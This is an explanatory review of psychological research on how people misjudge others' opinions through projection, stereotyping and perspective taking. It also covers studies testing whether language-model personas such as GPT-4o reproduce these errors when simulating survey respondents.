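# Human errors in judging other people's views, and whether language model personas repeat them

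## What it means to get another person's view right

People constantly estimate what other people think. A shopkeeper guesses what customers want, and a voter guesses what supporters of the other party believe. Psychologists have compared such guesses with what the other people report when asked, and found patterns in the mistakes. Guessers assume that others are like themselves, rely too much on group labels, and underestimate how much the members of a group differ. Researchers, companies and AI developers now give the same task to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking them to answer questions as a described person would. Whether the models make the same mistakes as humans matters most when someone uses their answers instead of asking the people concerned.

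Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, collected both kinds of guess about the same people. They asked 248 US Democrats and 252 US Republicans to rate their agreement with six statements about green consumption, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each participant also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers then instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer as a consumer who identifies with one party or the other.

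| Whose views | Their own average | The other party's guess | GPT-4o in their role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Republicans lean toward supporting green products, but Democrats thought they opposed them. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.57 points, and GPT-4o underestimated it by 0.64. Republicans were more accurate than GPT-4o about Democrats' support. They guessed slightly too low, while GPT-4o guessed too high by more than twice as much. The researchers did not ask Republicans to guess other Republicans' views, so the study does not measure how accurate they would have been.

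An in-group is a group the guesser belongs to, and any other group is an out-group. A perception gap is the difference between what people believe a group thinks and what its members report. Here, the gap is 1.57 points for Democrats judging Republicans.

### Projection, stereotyping and simply asking

Projection means using one's own view as the estimate of someone else's. The Republicans' guess about Democrats (3.96) lies between their own average (3.73) and the Democrats' true average (4.15), which is consistent with projection. This is weak evidence, since people who just avoid the ends of a scale would also guess too low. Projection alone cannot explain the Democrats' guess about Republicans, because it would have raised the guess towards the Democrats' own average of 4.15.

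Stereotyping here means treating group membership as more informative about a person's view than it is. Democrats and GPT-4o both did this with party labels. The real difference between the parties on these questions was 0.42 points. Democrats put Republicans 1.99 points below their own average answer, nearly five times the real difference, and the two GPT-4o roles stood 1.49 points apart, about three and a half times the real difference.

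Models can exaggerate the gap between parties more than people do. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a health insurance question from a long-running US election survey, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance. Republicans' own answers averaged 4.9 and Democrats' 3.1, a difference of 1.8. Survey respondents who placed the two parties on the same scale put them 2.25 apart, at 5.13 and 2.88. GPT-3.5, a much older model, put them 4.6 apart, at 6.9 and 2.3. The comparison may slightly overstate the respondents' error, because they placed the *party*, and a party's platform may well be more extreme than its voters' views. The respondents' figure also pools people from both parties, so it mixes judgments of their own party with judgments of the other.

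Perspective taking, which most people would recommend as the cure for both errors, is prone to them itself. It means imagining another person's point of view in order to infer what they think or feel. In *Be Mindwise*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley describes it as a combination of egocentrism and stereotyping, because people ask themselves "what would I think if I were one of them?" and have to fill in "one of them" from what they already believe. Perspective getting means learning the view from the person, by asking or listening. Epley's example is the 2010 US debate over letting gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly. A group of 1,167 retired officers imagined the effect on serving soldiers and warned that repealing the ban would eventually break the volunteer army. The Pentagon surveyed 115,052 soldiers, of whom 70 percent expected no effect or a good one. A year after repeal, a military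 study called it a "non-event".

Asking a language model to answer as a soldier does not fit neatly under either perspective getting (asking people for their views) or perspective taking (imagining their views). The user consults the model instead of asking soldiers, so this is a kind of perspective taking. But the model's training text includes much that soldiers wrote about themselves, as well as much that other people wrote about soldiers. Which of the two shapes the answer is an empirical question.

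### One answer, an average, a spread

A guess can be accurate in at least three ways. It can match one person's answer, the average of a group, or the spread within the group, which is how much the members' answers differ. Suppose five members of a group answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three guessers each try to predict all five answers. The last column shows the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer.

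| | Predictions for the five people | Exactly right | Average miss per person | Group average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | | | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| Guesser A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 of 5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Guesser B | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 of 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| Guesser C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.17 |

Guesser A gets the average exactly right but predicts no disagreement within the group. Guesser B gets both the average and the spread right but judges individuals very badly, worse than A does. Guesser C gets four of the five people exactly right but gets the average wrong.

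Each of these mismatches occurs in real studies. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) covers one survey question on which GPT-4o gave the same answer for practically every simulated respondent, although real people's answers varied substantially. That answer matched the real person's 79 percent of the time, so judging by individual accuracy alone would have made the simulation look successful.

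A simulation can get the average right and still understate how much people's answers vary. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, simulated answers on how willing each party is to subvert democracy. They measured how much more willing Democrats rated Republicans than Republicans rated their own party. The difference was 0.445 among people and 0.460 in a simulation using one method on GPT-4o. Their Cohen's *d*, which divides this difference by the standard deviation of the answers, was 1.887 for people and 3.604 for the simulation. These figures imply standard deviations of about 0.24 and 0.13, so the simulated answers varied only slightly more than half as much as the real ones.

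Scoring predictions of individuals' views is complicated because people do not reliably repeat their own answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a project that used long interviews to simulate 1,000 people and reported that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. That figure compares the simulations' accuracy with how well people reproduced their own survey answers two weeks later, so it is not the percentage of answers the simulations got right.

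The opening experiment tests only how well Democrats guessed the average Republican answer, since they were not asked how much Republicans differ from one another. The standard deviation of their guesses (1.03) measures how much Democrats disagreed about the typical Republican, so its closeness to the standard deviation of Republicans' own answers (1.06) does not show that Democrats judged the spread of Republican views correctly.

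### How a model answers as someone else

Persona simulation means asking a language model to answer as a described person or group member would. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used a typical version in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They sorted Americans into twenty groups by ideology, gender and race, and took 84 policy questions from a large national survey. For each group and question, they told GPT-4o mini to fill in the survey as a member of that group, write a short justification, and then pick one of the listed options. A program recorded the choice. They repeated every request twenty times, for a total of 33,600 requests, and compared the resulting distribution with the group's real answers. A simulated respondent is a persona whose answers a researcher treats like those of a survey participant.

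The repeats can differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random. Differences between the descriptions can also add variety. A description may be a party label, a list of demographic facts, an invented life story of several pages, or a real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts. Researchers call a persona based on a real person's data a digital twin.

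Researchers can also ask a model about a group directly instead of simulating its members. When Gong and colleagues asked what percentage of the group would choose each option, this took one request instead of twenty and did better than the repeated personas on every measure they used. The difference was largest for spread. On average, the standard deviation was 0.423 below the human one for the repeated personas and 0.042 above it for the direct estimates. A model may hold usable information about a group's disagreements even when its personas don't reproduce them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also distinguishes emulating respondents from estimating the distribution of their answers.

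Results also depend on which kind of model plays the persona. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training, much of it on human ratings of answers, turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. A researcher can tell a chat model that it is a survey respondent with a certain profile. A base model doesn't take instructions, so the researcher writes the beginning of a document, such as the heading "Survey respondent profile" followed by the profile and question, and the model continues the text.

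Kang and colleagues prefer base models for this work. They argue that the text these models are trained on contains millions of different voices, and that later training collapses them into one "homogenized voice", often liberal, professional and cautious. *SimBench* (2025) offers some support. It found that base models came closer to the human answers on questions where people disagreed widely, while instruction-tuned models did better where people mostly agreed. An instruction-tuned model might therefore be a reasonable choice for a user who cares about the average answer to an uncontroversial question.

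The appeal of simulating people with language models is mostly cost and reach. Hullman and colleagues list cheaper and larger studies, access to groups that are hard to recruit, and questionnaires longer than a human would tolerate. They also describe a more modest use, simulating a study to find flaws in its design before running it on people. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) adds uses in marketing, public relations, policymaking and content moderation, where a simulated rater can also spare a human from reading harmful material. AI developers could also consult personas about what people value when deciding how a system should behave.

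### When a mistake is the right answer

Suppose a researcher simulates a Democrat to study hostility between the parties. When asked what Republicans think about green products, the simulated Democrat ought to answer about 2.2, because that is what real Democrats say. An answer of 3.7 would describe Republicans accurately but misrepresent what Democrats believe about them. If someone else simulates a Republican to learn what Republicans think, the right answer is 3.7, and 2.2 would be a caricature. A model suited to both uses has to give each answer in the right role.

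*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tests whether digital twins reproduce a human misjudgment. Democrats in its human data overestimate Republicans' prejudice against them by 23.95 points, and a twin that shows no such gap fails. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) also tests whether models can predict a mistaken belief. Worldwide, 69 percent of people say they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people believe that only 43 percent would. Four models had to predict this belief in each of 125 countries. Given the true level of willingness and other national statistics, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicted an average gap of 27.3 percentage points, compared with 28.7 in the surveys. Such predictions would help a campaign decide where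 to correct the misperception, but a government that took them as a measure of public support would badly underestimate it.

Lira Luttges and colleagues had the opposite purpose, to let partisans learn about the other side. After participants talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing an opponent, their estimates of the other party moved closer to the truth by an average of 0.39 points on the five-point scale. The researchers' explanation is that the model only has to be less wrong than the person learning from it. It was clearly less wrong than Democrats, but on average it was more wrong than Republicans (it estimated 4.58 and they estimated 3.96, when the true value was 4.15), and Republicans still improved a little. One possible reason is that they moved only a small way from 3.96 towards 4.58, which brought them nearer to 4.15. If so, Republicans who trusted the model completely would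 have ended up further from the truth than they began. The accuracy result comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the researchers treat it with more caution than their other findings.

### The same signature

A model has the same error signature as people if it errs in the same direction, on the same questions and about the same groups. In the opening case, GPT-4o matched the human signature when the target was Republicans but not when it was Democrats. For Democrats, people guessed too low and the model guessed too high.

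People and language models may make the same error for different reasons. A Democrat may underrate Republicans' concern for the environment because of the politicians who appear on the news, because they dislike Republicans, or because they have no Republican friends. None of these explanations obviously applies to GPT-4o. Its low score might come from training text in which outsiders describe Republicans, from the later training that made it a chat model, or from the prompt, which offered little beyond the party label. A fuller description would help if the prompt were the cause, but might do nothing if the training were.

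Powdthavee and Geiger point out that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model worked out its prediction or had absorbed the answer in training. To test this, they reversed the figures for people's own willingness to pay, giving high-willingness countries low numbers and vice versa, which should make a model that works from the figures less accurate. The average error rose by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and by 1.6 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while swapping the countries' names changed little. They conclude that the models reason from the inputs, in a way that resembles human projection with a downward bias. The evidence is weaker for Claude, the most accurate of the four models, because its error rose by only 0.8 points and the change was not statistically significant. Even for the others, the resemblance is limited, because a person who projects starts from their own opinion,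 while these models started from a national average that the researchers had put in the prompt.

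## Theories of when guesses about others succeed and fail

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether projection is a mistake. The argument that it is one developed from Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student decided privately whether to do it, then estimated what percentage of other students would agree.

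| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

For both signs, students who agreed to wear the sign gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. This is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. The effect is a difference between two groups' guesses, so it doesn't require anyone to overestimate how popular their own choice is. Students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how many others would agree. Ross and colleagues give the example of a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows few people would do the same, but he thinks it less strange than other people do.

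Their questionnaire studies found the same pattern. They gave 320 students short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use their filmed remark in an advertisement. Students who preferred the first option estimated that 65.7 percent of their peers would choose it, while students who preferred the second estimated that 48.5 percent would choose the first. The effect was less consistent across 34 questions about traits, habits and expectations. The difference went in the predicted direction for 32 of them, but only 17 differences were statistically significant even by a lenient test, and questions about everyday activities such as watching television showed almost no effect.

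### One's own answer as evidence

Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, argues that people can reason correctly and still disagree, because they have seen different evidence. He first published this objection ten years earlier. It answers the claim that when two groups of students give different estimates of the same number, at least one group must be wrong, which was largely why the consensus was called false. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. The person who draws a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the share of blue chips than the person who draws a red one. A single chip has to count as evidence, because if the first should make no difference, neither should the second or, by the same logic, the hundred-thousandth. A student's own decision about the sign is also a sample of one, as informative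 about Stanford students as any other single student's decision.

The same reasoning also predicts how large the difference should be. If every proportion of blue chips seems equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of that proportion is two thirds after drawing a blue chip and one third after drawing a red one. The students' estimates were close to these values, averaging 62.2 percent among those who agreed and 33.0 percent among those who refused across the two signs. The match is probably partly luck, because the students must have already known something about other students, and the more they knew, the less their own answer should have changed their estimates.

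Projection works better the more similar the two people are. If they would give the same answer to 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, one who guesses the other's answers by giving their own will be right 70 percent of the time. If they agree on only 30 percent, the same reasoning is right 30 percent of the time, and the guesser would do better to assume the opposite of their own view. The value of projection also depends on what other information the guesser has. A stereotype that is right 60 percent of the time is less accurate than projection for the first pair but twice as accurate for the second.

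Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people give their own views the right weight when predicting the views of others. He had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. Overall, 65 percent would have been more accurate if they had given their own views *more* weight. The share who gave their own views too much weight was 63 percent for predictions about consumers, but only 16 percent for fellow students and 24 percent for spouses. Hoch's explanation is that people had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so their own views were often the best evidence they had.

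People may still project more than the evidence justifies. To test for that, a researcher needs to know what errors someone would make if they projected the right amount, and Dawes's smallest example shows this. Two of three people agree with one statement, and one of the three agrees with another. All three know these proportions, but not which statement is the popular one. Someone who agrees with a statement should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is the popular one, so their best estimate of its support is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Their best estimate for the statement they disagree with is 4/9. The average squared error is then 2/81, slightly lower than the 1/36 they would get by always guessing one half. On the statements that people agree with, the two people in the majority guess 1/9 too low and the person in the minority guesses 2/9 too high, so the errors add up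 to zero. If people's errors instead lean towards their own views, they are projecting too much.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) tested for this lean by showing 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality test, and asking whether they agreed and what percentage of people would. Some students first read an explanation of the bias, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, and some got both. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed. The correlation between a student's own answers and their errors averaged 0.16, which is small but reliably above zero, and neither the explanation nor the feedback reliably reduced it. In another of the experiments, people still leaned towards their own answer after seeing 20 randomly chosen people all give the same answer. That is hard to explain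 by supposing that people's friends resemble them and that they were generalizing reasonably from an unrepresentative sample.

People may disagree about what others think partly because they interpret the question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect on questions that people can interpret in different ways. If two people are asked whether they like modern art, one might think of Matisse and the other of a pile of bricks. Each could be right about how most people would react to the art they have in mind.

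People seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment in which people projected too much when judging the general population or their own gender, but not when judging the other gender. *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005) describes emotional perspective taking as two judgments. People predict how they would react, then adjust for how the other person differs from them, which is much like Epley's mix of egocentrism and stereotyping.

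### Exaggerating a real difference

In *Stereotypes* (2016), Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues argue that stereotypes usually exaggerate a real difference between groups, which psychologists call the "kernel of truth" hypothesis. In their account, the traits that come to mind first are those more common in the group than elsewhere, even if few members have them. For example, many people think of Florida's residents as elderly, though only about 17 percent are over 65 and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the rest of the United States. Florida differs most from other states in its share of over-65s, so people give that group too much weight.

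For each possible answer, the calculation divides the share of the group that gives it by the share of a comparison group that gives it. It then multiplies the group's true share by this ratio, which gives distinctive answers more weight, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The general version raises the ratio to a power that sets how strong the stereotype is; here the power is 1. The two groups in this example are invented, and they answer on a three-point scale.

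| Answer | Group A | Group B | Ratio of A to B | A's share × ratio | Group A as believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (oppose) | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 10 | 7.7% |
| 2 (neutral) | 40% | 40% | 1 | 40 | 30.8% |
| 3 (support) | 40% | 20% | 2 | 80 | 61.5% |

Group A's average rises from 2.2 to 2.54. Group B's falls from 1.8 to 1.46 by the same calculation, so a real gap of 0.4 becomes a believed gap of 1.08. Group A's members also seem more alike than they are, because the standard deviation of their answers drops from 0.75 to 0.63.

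Under this theory, people often underestimate how much a group's views vary, but not always. If one group has more members at both extremes than the group it is compared with, both extremes are distinctive of it, and people will think it more divided than it is. A study that finds people overestimating the spread therefore doesn't refute the theory.

For two groups that are fairly similar, Bordalo and colleagues derive a simpler formula for the averages, where g is the strength of the stereotype:

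believed mean of A = (1 + g) × true mean of A − g × true mean of B

With true means of 5 and 3 and g = 0.5, the believed means are 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 for A and 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 for B. The gap doubles from 2 to 4. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2g, so a gap of zero stays at zero. The formula is only an approximation and can give values outside the scale when groups are far apart. With the same g, true means of 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale would give believed means of 8 and 0.

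Evidence on American politics fits the direction of the theory well. Bordalo and colleagues used a questionnaire on 45 moral issues, in which liberals and conservatives gave their own positions or guessed those of a typical liberal or conservative. They added 66 comparisons from the US national election survey, covering ten issues in different years. The believed gap between liberals and conservatives was larger than the real one in 109 of the 111 cases, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. The size of the error varied a lot between questions. Guesses about conservatives were off by only 0.09 points on whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, but by 1.06 points on whether caring for someone weak or vulnerable matters to right and wrong, where people thought conservatives were less concerned than they were. Few conservatives gave the answers most distinctive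 of conservatives on the second question, and the theory predicts the largest errors in such cases.

The formula fits less well on amounts. It correctly predicts that beliefs about conservatives depend on where liberals really stand. When liberals' true position is one point more conservative and conservatives' true position is the same, people place conservatives 0.58 points less far to the right. But the formula also predicts that a one-point change in a group's own position will move beliefs about that group by more than a point, and the estimates were 0.96 for conservatives and 0.73 for liberals. People may also be pulling their guesses towards some middle value, which the formula leaves out.

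Surveys can't establish that the comparison group causes the exaggeration, so Bordalo and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 301 people looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same colors in the same numbers, 35 percent of people wrongly said that green was the more common color among the girls. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46 percent made that mistake, although the girls' shirts hadn't changed. Results from their other experiments were more mixed, and the more complicated designs produced the expected effect in three of five samples. If language models behave similarly, a simulated Republican's answers could depend on whether the prompt also mentions Democrats. Jeoung and colleagues fitted the formula to language models' guesses about the two parties.

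The value of g also need not be the same for every issue. *Stereotypes and Politics* (Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang, 2020) found that people exaggerate party differences more on issues they consider important. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) extend the idea to whole societies, where stereotypes amplify disagreement between whichever economic or cultural groups are in open conflict at the time.

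In the experiment on green consumption by Lira Luttges and colleagues, no single value of g fits both parties' guesses. Democrats' guess about Republicans requires a g of about 3.7. Republicans' guess about Democrats requires a negative g, because Republicans underestimated the difference. GPT-4o's answers correspond to a g of 1.5 for Republicans and 1.0 for Democrats.

### Guessing as estimation

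Projection and stereotyping explain which way a guess goes wrong. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) examine how averaging several guesses affects the error. They treat perspective taking as a statistical problem in which people and language models both estimate a number they cannot see, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic.

Suppose k people guess this share. Each guess equals the truth, plus a bias that all the guessers have in common, plus a personal error. The personal errors average out to zero, each has variance V, and any two of them have correlation r. They might be correlated because the guessers read the same news or grew up in the same culture. The average of the k guesses misses the truth by the bias plus the average personal error, so its expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance of that average. To find the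 variance, add up the k variances and the k(k−1) covariances of rV each, and divide by k²:

[kV + k(k−1)rV] / k² = rV + (1−r)V/k

The complete formula is therefore:

error = bias² + rV + (1−r)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as the number of guessers grows. With a bias of 0.1, V = 0.04 and r = 0.25, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03/k. This is 0.05 for one guesser, 0.023 for ten and 0.02 for an unlimited crowd. The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 22, 15 and 14 percentage points.

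The same arithmetic applies to perspective getting. Randomly chosen group members who answer honestly for themselves are an unbiased sample of their group, but their answers vary a lot. If 70 percent of the group would say yes, the variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table compares these group members with the guessers above and with a hypothetical language model. The model has a bias of 0.15, which is larger than the guessers' bias, but it gives nearly the same answer every time (a variance of 0.001, with independent repeats).

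| Answers averaged | People guessing | One model, asked repeatedly | Members answering for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

One answer from this model is a better estimate of the group's average than one person's guess, and much better than one member's own opinion. The core of Amin and colleagues' argument for language models, which they go on to test against people, is that consistency can matter more than bias when there is only money for a few answers. But asking the model a hundred times barely improves the estimate, and averaging the opinions of eleven randomly chosen members would give a better one than any number of guessers or repeated model answers. A simulated survey with thousands of respondents can look very precise and still have the same bias as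 a single answer.

Projection can average out when the guessers differ from one another. The behavioral science blog Data Colada describes a study in which people guessed what others had bought at the grocery store. Each person guessed badly and relied on their own purchases, but the average of everyone's guesses had a correlation of 0.95 with the truth. People who buy detergent guess too high and people who don't buy it guess too low, so in a mixed crowd these errors mostly cancel. If every guesser comes from the same out-group, they may all project in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error. The same would be true of repeated answers from a single language model that consistently leans towards one view.

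Amin and colleagues split the bias into two parts, which are knowing the group poorly and judging poorly from what one knows. In their example, an older person guesses how members of Generation Z would react to the slang word "slay". The guesser may think mainly of the few young people they know, who aren't typical. The guesser may also read the word as violent, when young people use it as praise, and would then guess wrong even with a perfect picture of who belongs to the generation.

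Knowing a group poorly means picturing the wrong mixture of members. Suppose that 80 percent of a group are moderates, of whom 30 percent support a policy, and 20 percent are activists, of whom 90 percent do. True support is 42 percent. Someone who pictures the group as half activists will guess 60 percent, even if they know exactly what moderates and activists think. The wrong mixture causes no error if both kinds of member support the policy at the same rate, and the error grows as their rates diverge. Stereotyping, as Bordalo and colleagues describe it, is one way to get the mixture wrong, because it gives distinctive members too much weight. Amin and colleagues add that a language model might give weight to a kind of member who doesn't exist, a danger they consider specific to these models.

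The two parts contribute the square of their sum to the error, so two biases of 0.05 in the same direction contribute 0.01, twice what they would contribute separately, and two in opposite directions contribute nothing. Amin and colleagues expect the biases to be in the same direction when people judge an out-group. A man guessing how women judge harassment may think of too few of the women most sensitive to it and also apply his own higher threshold. They expect this to happen less in language models, because a model's knowledge comes mostly from the first stage of training, while its way of answering comes more from later training and the prompt. The formula doesn't guarantee this hypothesis, and later training could just as well push the answers further toward a stereotype the model had already learned.

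### Signatures to test for

These theories, taken together, suggest six patterns to look for in people and in language models.

- Errors lean towards the guesser's own view. It isn't enough for the estimates to track that view, because good reasoning can produce that too. For a language model, the nearest thing to an own view is the answer it gives without a persona.
- The believed gap between two groups is larger than the real gap and in the same direction.
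- The believed within-group spread is smaller than the real spread, except possibly where a group really is unusually divided.
- Errors are larger about out-groups than about in-groups. A language model has no group of its own, so the closest test is whether it does worse on groups that its training text covers thinly or mostly in outsiders' words.
- Meta-perceptions, which are beliefs about how another group sees one's own, are exaggerated. If Democrats rate their own party 80 out of 100 and Republicans rate it 30, a g of 0.2 would make Democrats think that Republicans rate it 20.
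- Accuracy rises when the guesser gets new information about the group, and doesn't rise when someone only tells them to imagine its point of view. New information can correct a wrong picture of the group. An instruction to imagine adds no facts, so it could help only with the judging.

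## Experiments on people asked to take another's perspective

Most people expect that trying to see things from someone else's point of view will help them understand that person. For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 online workers to read about one of eight tests of understanding other people and predict how trying to take the other person's perspective would affect scores. About 68 percent expected people who did this to score higher than people who simply took the test, 16 percent expected them to score lower, and 16 percent expected no difference. The psychologists had begun with much the same expectation, and they ran 25 experiments because they kept looking for a task on which perspective taking would raise accuracy.

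In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers in standard tests. In the most common test, they looked at 24 photographs of faces and said whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In others, they judged emotions from body postures or from pictures of people's eyes, tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones in 20 short videos, or tried to spot which of ten people on video were lying about topics such as their happiest childhood memory. One randomly chosen group read instructions to adopt the other person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person", and the control group got no advice.

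The perspective takers reported trying harder than the control group to adopt the other person's view, and they took longer to answer, but they were slightly less accurate. In the first experiment they identified an average of 17.9 of the 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group. Individual results were inconsistent. Of 16 comparisons, three showed significantly lower accuracy and one showed significantly higher accuracy. The fake-smile test produced the higher result and one of the lower ones.

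Photographs of strangers give a perspective taker little information, so the next nine experiments mostly used romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation. Participants guessed how the other person would rate activities such as bowling and doing the dishes, film posters, jokes, works of art, or statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". The control group either got no advice or could use whatever strategy they thought best. Perspective takers' guesses were off by slightly more on average than the control group's. The groups didn't reliably differ in the number of exactly correct guesses or in the correlation between guesses and real answers.

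Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.23, 95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen perspective taker would score higher than a randomly chosen control participant about 44 percent of the time. Most of the experiments were small, often with around 30 people per group, so the pooled figure is more reliable than any single result. It rules out even a small average benefit on tasks like these. It is less clear why perspective taking slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers also tried telling people to think hard, follow their intuition or copy the facial expressions they saw, but none of these instructions raised accuracy or explained the result.

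Perspective taking had no consistent effect on confidence. It made people less confident about strangers in pictures and videos (*d* = −0.20), but not about people they had met. The pooled effect was −0.10, which was not quite statistically significant. People guessing about someone they knew were badly overconfident whether or not they were asked to take that person's perspective. In one experiment, control participants thought they had predicted their partner's exact rating for about 24 of 37 activities, but they got about 12 right.

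In two of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues also told some people to concentrate on what their partner thinks or has said and done, instead of imagining being the partner, and the results hardly changed. The choice of instruction is a less important limitation than the control group, whose members were already trying to work out what someone else thought because the task required it. The experiments therefore test whether extra imagining improves a guess, not whether thinking about other people is better than ignoring them. Eyal and colleagues suggest that a politician might still benefit from a reminder to consider what they already know about citizens' attitudes before proposing a policy.

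No other team appears to have repeated the whole set of experiments. Later work mostly accepts the result. For example, *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* (2025) describes perspective taking as useful against egocentric bias but not as a reliable way to judge others accurately.

### Less projection without more accuracy

Perspective taking does seem to make people less egocentric, which may explain its good reputation. In four of their experiments, Eyal and colleagues also used a puzzle in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room, and her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants, who knew about the move, estimated how likely Vicki was to look in the red container first. Perspective takers gave lower estimates than the control group (28 percent against 39 percent in one experiment).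 In this puzzle, a less egocentric estimate has to be more accurate, because Vicki can't know that the violin was moved.

Whether perspective taking makes guesses about opinions more accurate depends on how similar the two people are. Suppose someone would answer 6 on a seven-point scale, and guesses their partner's answer by averaging their own with the midpoint of 4. If they give their own answer 80 percent of the weight, they guess 5.6. If perspective taking reduces that weight to 40 percent, they guess 4.8. The first guess is closer if the partner would also answer 6, but the second is closer if the partner would answer 4.

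| Partner's real answer | Miss when guessing 5.6 | Miss when guessing 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (they agree) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 (they disagree) | 3.6 | 2.8 |

If the couple agree on three questions out of four, projecting less raises the average error from 1.2 to 1.6. A researcher who used only the question they disagree on would see the error fall from 3.6 to 2.8, and might conclude that perspective taking had produced insight, even though the guesser had learned nothing about the partner.

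Eyal and colleagues argue that earlier studies often made this mistake, because researchers deliberately chose pairs whose views were known to differ, such as buyers and sellers, opposing negotiators, or Republicans and Democrats. They compare this to curing someone of a habit of guessing tails and then testing them with a two-headed coin. Someone with real insight could tell which questions two people disagree on and which they agree on, so a fair test has to include both. One earlier experiment reported that perspective takers were better at picking out generous partners in a money game, but the researchers had invented the partners and scored the guesses against their own assessment of them.

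Relying less on stereotypes also doesn't guarantee more accurate judgments. In an experiment that Eyal and colleagues cite, perspective taking made young people use stereotypes less when judging an older person. Beliefs about age are among the more accurate stereotypes, so those judgments may well have become less accurate.

In their own data, projection and accuracy were only loosely connected. In one experiment on partners' opinions, perspective taking cut the correlation between people's own answers and their guesses from 0.57 to 0.37, but the average error barely changed, from 1.56 to 1.52 points. The number of exactly correct guesses rose from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 21, but fell from 4.6 to 4.0 in a second experiment with the same statements. In several experiments, the researchers also tested the opposite instruction, to assume that the other person saw the world exactly as the participant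 did. This increased projection considerably (*d* = 0.64) without significantly reducing accuracy. Married couples in Hoch's study would have guessed more accurately if they had projected more.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose that egocentric errors arise because people use their own view as an anchor and adjust away from it too little. People adjust in steps and stop at the first estimate that seems plausible, which leaves them too close to their own view.

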